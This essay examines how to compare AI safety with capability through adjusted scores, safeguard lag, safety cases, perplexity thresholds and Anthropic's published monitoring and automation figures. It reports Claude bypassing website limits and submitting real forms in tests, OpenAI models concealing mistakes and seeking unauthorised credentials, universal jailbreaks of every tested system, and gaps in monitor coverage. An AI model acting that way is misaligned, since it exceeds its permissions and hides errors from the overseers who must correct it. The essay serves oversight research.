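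Rotating the tests also interrupts the trend data needed to judge whether safety is keeping up with capabilities. Running the old and new tests side by side for a year would connect their results, but it would double the work.

Bevan and Hood prefer unpredictable checks. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. A regulator could likewise publish a list of 30 safety tests and draw five at random for each model. A company would then have to prepare for all 30, which is more expensive, and the draw might miss the one test its model would have failed.

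Monitoring can fail when people can predict how it works. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients. An analysis of old records found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known about the monitoring and its thresholds, he would have kept the number of deaths below them. An AI safety test that works well on past models may fail in the same way once developers know that regulators will rely on it.

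Outside audits can catch cheating that no choice of indicator would prevent. In an American experiment, a Texarkana school district paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers. Spot checks of English hospitals found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of 41 trusts. Bevan and Hood also recommend visits, because staff often tell inspectors things that don't appear in the data.

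To be properly audited, an AI company would have to give outsiders access to training records, staff lists and unpublished results. The auditors would need to understand the systems well, and many people who do already work for the companies or hope to. They would also need to be free to report bad news. Soviet supervisors often ignored or encouraged cheating by factories because their own superiors judged them by the same output figures. A government that has promised voters a rise in safety research would have a similar reason not to check too closely how companies count it.

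## Which comparisons can be defended?

Researchers can compare safety with capability without dividing one by the other or merging them into an index. The main alternatives are:

| Comparison | What it needs | What it shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety score against the score expected at that capability | Many models tested on the same benchmarks | Whether a model is safer than its ability predicts | The expected score depends on the sample of models |
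| The time from a dangerous ability to a working safeguard | Agreed tests for both | Whether safeguards are arriving sooner | Recent gaps are unfinished, and starting dates are uncertain |
| Protection against a required standard | A stated ability, a stated use and a pass mark | Whether the protection is sufficient | Someone has to choose the pass mark, and it is often the developer |
| Separate measures published together | Definitions that stay the same over time | Which quantities are changing, and how fast | Readers have to weigh them |

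### Comparing models at the same capability

Suppose that safety scores across many models follow the line

expected safety score = 50 + 0.4 × capability.

The line predicts a safety score of 70 for a model with a capability of 50, and 82 for one with a capability of 80. If they score 70 and 79, the more capable model has the higher raw score but the worse result for its capability, because it is three points below the line and the other model is on it. As with differential safety progress, funders care most about the distance from the line and customers about the raw score.

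Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika set out the idea behind adjusted scores in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They ask researchers to analyse the "safety-capabilities balance" of their own work by explaining how it improves safety more than general capabilities and how it might speed capabilities up. They also ask whether general cognitive ability already predicts the property being studied. Researchers answer these questions in words, whereas an adjusted score quantifies part of the answer.

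Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment by ranking models on a safety test, a second outcome and knowledge (the average of MMLU and GPQA). They then removed the part of the first two rankings that knowledge predicted and correlated what was left. Models that were safer on AgentHarm than their knowledge predicted also tended to resist jailbreaks better than predicted, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97). This is encouraging, but the interval is wide and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

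The expected line can also slope downwards. Among 21 models, knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. On such a test, a new model could score lower than its predecessor and still be safer than its capability predicts.

The main weakness is that the line depends on which models the researchers tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, but leaving out a single developer could move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. In the invented example, leaving out one developer with unusually safe models might lower the expected score at a capability of 80 from 82 to 78. The model that scored 79 would then be one point above expectation instead of three below. The measure of capability matters too. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests, which don't cover planning or tool use, so the adjusted safety score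 may still reflect much of an agent's ability.

An adjusted score also measures a model's safety only relative to other models. If every developer neglected safety equally, all their models would be close to the fitted line, however dangerous they were.

### How far behind are the safeguards?

A lag measure uses months for both sides:

lag = date a safeguard first passes its test − date the dangerous ability first appears.

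A negative lag means the safeguard was ready first. People outside the field can easily understand this measure, and it shows more directly than most indicators whether safety is keeping up.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the necessary data. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. On the safety side, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safeguards) rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

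These two improvements are measured in different units, so the institute would need to set a threshold for each before it could calculate a lag between them. The lag could run from when a model first completes an expert-level cyber task to when a model with that ability resists universal jailbreaks for, say, 100 hours of expert effort. A stricter safeguard threshold that allowed no bypass at all would not have been met, because the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

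If a report measures the lag between a dangerous ability and an adequate safeguard, leaving out abilities that still lack one will nearly always make recent progress look too fast. Suppose that one ability appeared in January 2024 and had an adequate safeguard 12 months later, and that another appeared in January 2025 and had one after eight months. A third appeared in January 2026 and still has none in December. The two finished cases average ten months, and lags seem to be getting shorter. But the third lag is already at least 11 months, so the improvement may have ended.

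The starting date is uncertain because companies use models internally before releasing them. If a company had a dangerous model for four months before releasing it, a lag measured from the release date would be four months too short. A safeguard that passed its test can later fail when somebody invents a new attack, so the test needs repeating.

Even a constant lag can become more dangerous if capabilities grow faster. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, it doubles once during an eight-month lag. If it doubles every four months, it quadruples in that time.

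### Is the protection sufficient?

A developer can write a safety case to show that a model has enough protection for its abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems don't pose unacceptable risk.

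Suppose a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and a developer wants to offer it to the public. The safety case might claim that fewer than one in 10,000 requests for such guidance will succeed. By the rule of three, supporting that claim from tests alone would take about 30,000 independent, realistic attempts with no successes. The developer would also have to explain why attackers are unlikely to find a method that the tests missed, and why one success in 10,000 is tolerable.

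This comparison uses capability only to set the standard that the safeguards must meet, so nobody needs to convert it into units of safety. If the next model is more capable, the developer has to write a new case, even if the safeguards haven't changed. A verdict of "sufficient" doesn't show how narrowly a system passed, so the case should include the margin.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

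Thresholds can also apply to development itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to cross certain capability limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone, given in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

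He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token).

OpenAI's loss on its main test set, which consists of its own internal code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (lower is better). A more recent model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

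Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't capture anything a model gains after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Reasoning models appeared in that period and time horizons rose many times over, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress.

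Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Companies' figures are hard to compare as well, because companies use different test sets and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, dividing the text the same way, and reported 0.819.

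The proposal has the right form because it ties a level of capability to a safety requirement without requiring the two to share a scale. So far the capability side is much better defined. Developers would still have to agree on the limit, the milestone and who decides whether they have reached it.

### Who sets the threshold?

Developers mostly set their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies in which companies state when insufficient protections would lead them to halt development or deployment. The companies may revise these policies as they learn more about the risks. This is reasonable in principle, since a threshold set with little knowledge of the risks may be a bad one. But a company about to cross its own threshold has a strong commercial incentive to conclude that the threshold was too strict.

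Even when a threshold stays the same, the company still has to interpret the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because there were problems with the sample size, the questions and their framing, and because well-calibrated answers are difficult to get.

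How staff productivity converts to research progress is also disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold gain and guesses that a roughly fivefold gain in labour speed would be enough. If staff did work four times as fast, Anthropic would be far from doubling its progress by the first estimate but close by the second. Neither conversion is well established, so a threshold based on either would be easy to dispute after the fact.

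Outsiders could set the thresholds instead, or at least judge whether a company has crossed them. They would be less tempted to move a threshold for commercial reasons, but they would need enough access to understand the evidence.

### Anthropic's measurements of research and oversight

A company can also publish measures of capability and oversight without combining them. In September 2026, Anthropic did this with figures on how much AI research its models perform and how well it oversees their actions, alongside the shares of computing power discussed earlier. It plans to report them regularly.

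The research measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

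Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate the contribution of other copies of itself, or mistake a confident progress report for finished work. People could check for these errors by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

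The oversight figures for August describe the company's most-used internal platform:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agents working at any one time | About 30,000 |
| Actions that pass through a monitor before the agent carries them out | 100% |
| Decisions the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000, out of more than 1 billion |
| Transcripts that a second, slower system flags for automated review | About 100,000 a week, or 1–2 per 1,000 |
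| Highest-priority cases that go to people | About 50 a week |

The 100% figure measures the monitor's coverage, not its accuracy. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that agents tried something harmful that often and the monitor caught every attempt. It could also mean that they tried ten times as often and the monitor missed 90% of the attempts, or that most of the blocks were false alarms. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, much as researchers plant flaws in models to test auditors.

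Coverage can also stay at 100% while people review a smaller share of the transcripts. The figures imply that the slower system examines about 50–100 million transcripts a week, so people, who review 50 cases a week, see roughly one in every 1–2 million. If the number of transcripts doubled and people still reviewed 50 cases a week, that share would halve.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic found one incident from 18 July only on 28 September, 72 days later. The delay suggests that Anthropic should publish how long it takes to discover incidents next to the share of actions it monitors. It doesn't prove that the published monitoring figures are wrong, because the monitoring may not have covered the system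 involved.

The figures indicate that AI-led research at Anthropic grew very quickly between February and August, and that in August every agent action on its main platform passed through an automated monitor. They can't yet show whether oversight kept pace, which would require oversight figures for both months and an estimate of what the monitors miss.

### How outsiders responded

Before Anthropic's index came out, a commenter on the Redwood Research blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people at a company complete 100 tasks a month, then get AI agents to do 35 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The AI-led share rises from zero to 26%, although people do as much as before and the extra work may be worth very little. The objection is a good one, and it means the 26% can't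 be read as a gain in speed.

Naam complained in November that Anthropic hadn't released data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's. The two companies also tend to publish different things. In the same week that Anthropic published its automation figures, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, Scripps News reported, including models that concealed mistakes and sought credentials they weren't authorised to have. Readers therefore couldn't compare the two companies on either automation or incidents.

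An outside assessment by METR came closer to measuring the gain in speed. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work.

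Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She may be right, but if the threshold means a doubling of the pace, the range extends both above and below it.

Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Letting readers check the estimate does conflict with protecting those details, and METR handled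 the conflict well by listing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like those above. This would be a considerable improvement on a company rating itself, provided the evaluators can publish unwelcome conclusions.

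### What a comparison should report

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety score also state what it measures, how it is calculated and which models took the test. A comparison between safety and capability should add who did the measuring, how uncertain the result is, and whether other reasonable choices would change the verdict. For the invented model with a capability of 80, the report could be as short as this:

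| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the test measure? | The share of 1,000 harmful requests the model refused, compared with the share expected at its capability |
| Who measured it? | An outside laboratory, with free access from the developer, which could not edit the results |
| On which sample? | 30 models from eight developers, all released in the past 18 months |
| How uncertain is the result? | Three points below expectation, with a 95% interval from seven below to one above |
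| Do other reasonable choices change the verdict? | Yes: without one developer's models in the sample, the model is one point above expectation |

A fair headline would be that the model is about as safe as expected for its capability. Without the last two rows, it would probably have been that the model is less safe than expected. Researchers should choose the alternative calculations before they see the results. Otherwise, they could report only the ones that agree with their conclusion.

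The obvious objection, as with company grades, is that decision-makers need one number. A minister with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting won't read five rows of qualifications for each of a dozen risks, and if experts refuse to summarize them, someone less careful may do it instead.

But a decision usually needs one answer, which doesn't have to be a score for safety as a whole. For a release, the answer could be whether the safeguards meet the standard for each serious risk. For a research programme on cybersecurity, it could be that safeguards are nine months behind the abilities they are meant to contain, compared with 12 months a year ago. Both answers are specific and short enough for a headline. A minister dividing a budget between cyber and biological risks has a harder task, because they must also decide how much each risk matters. Choosing the weights for an index would involve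 the same decision, so the minister might as well make it openly and publish the reasons.
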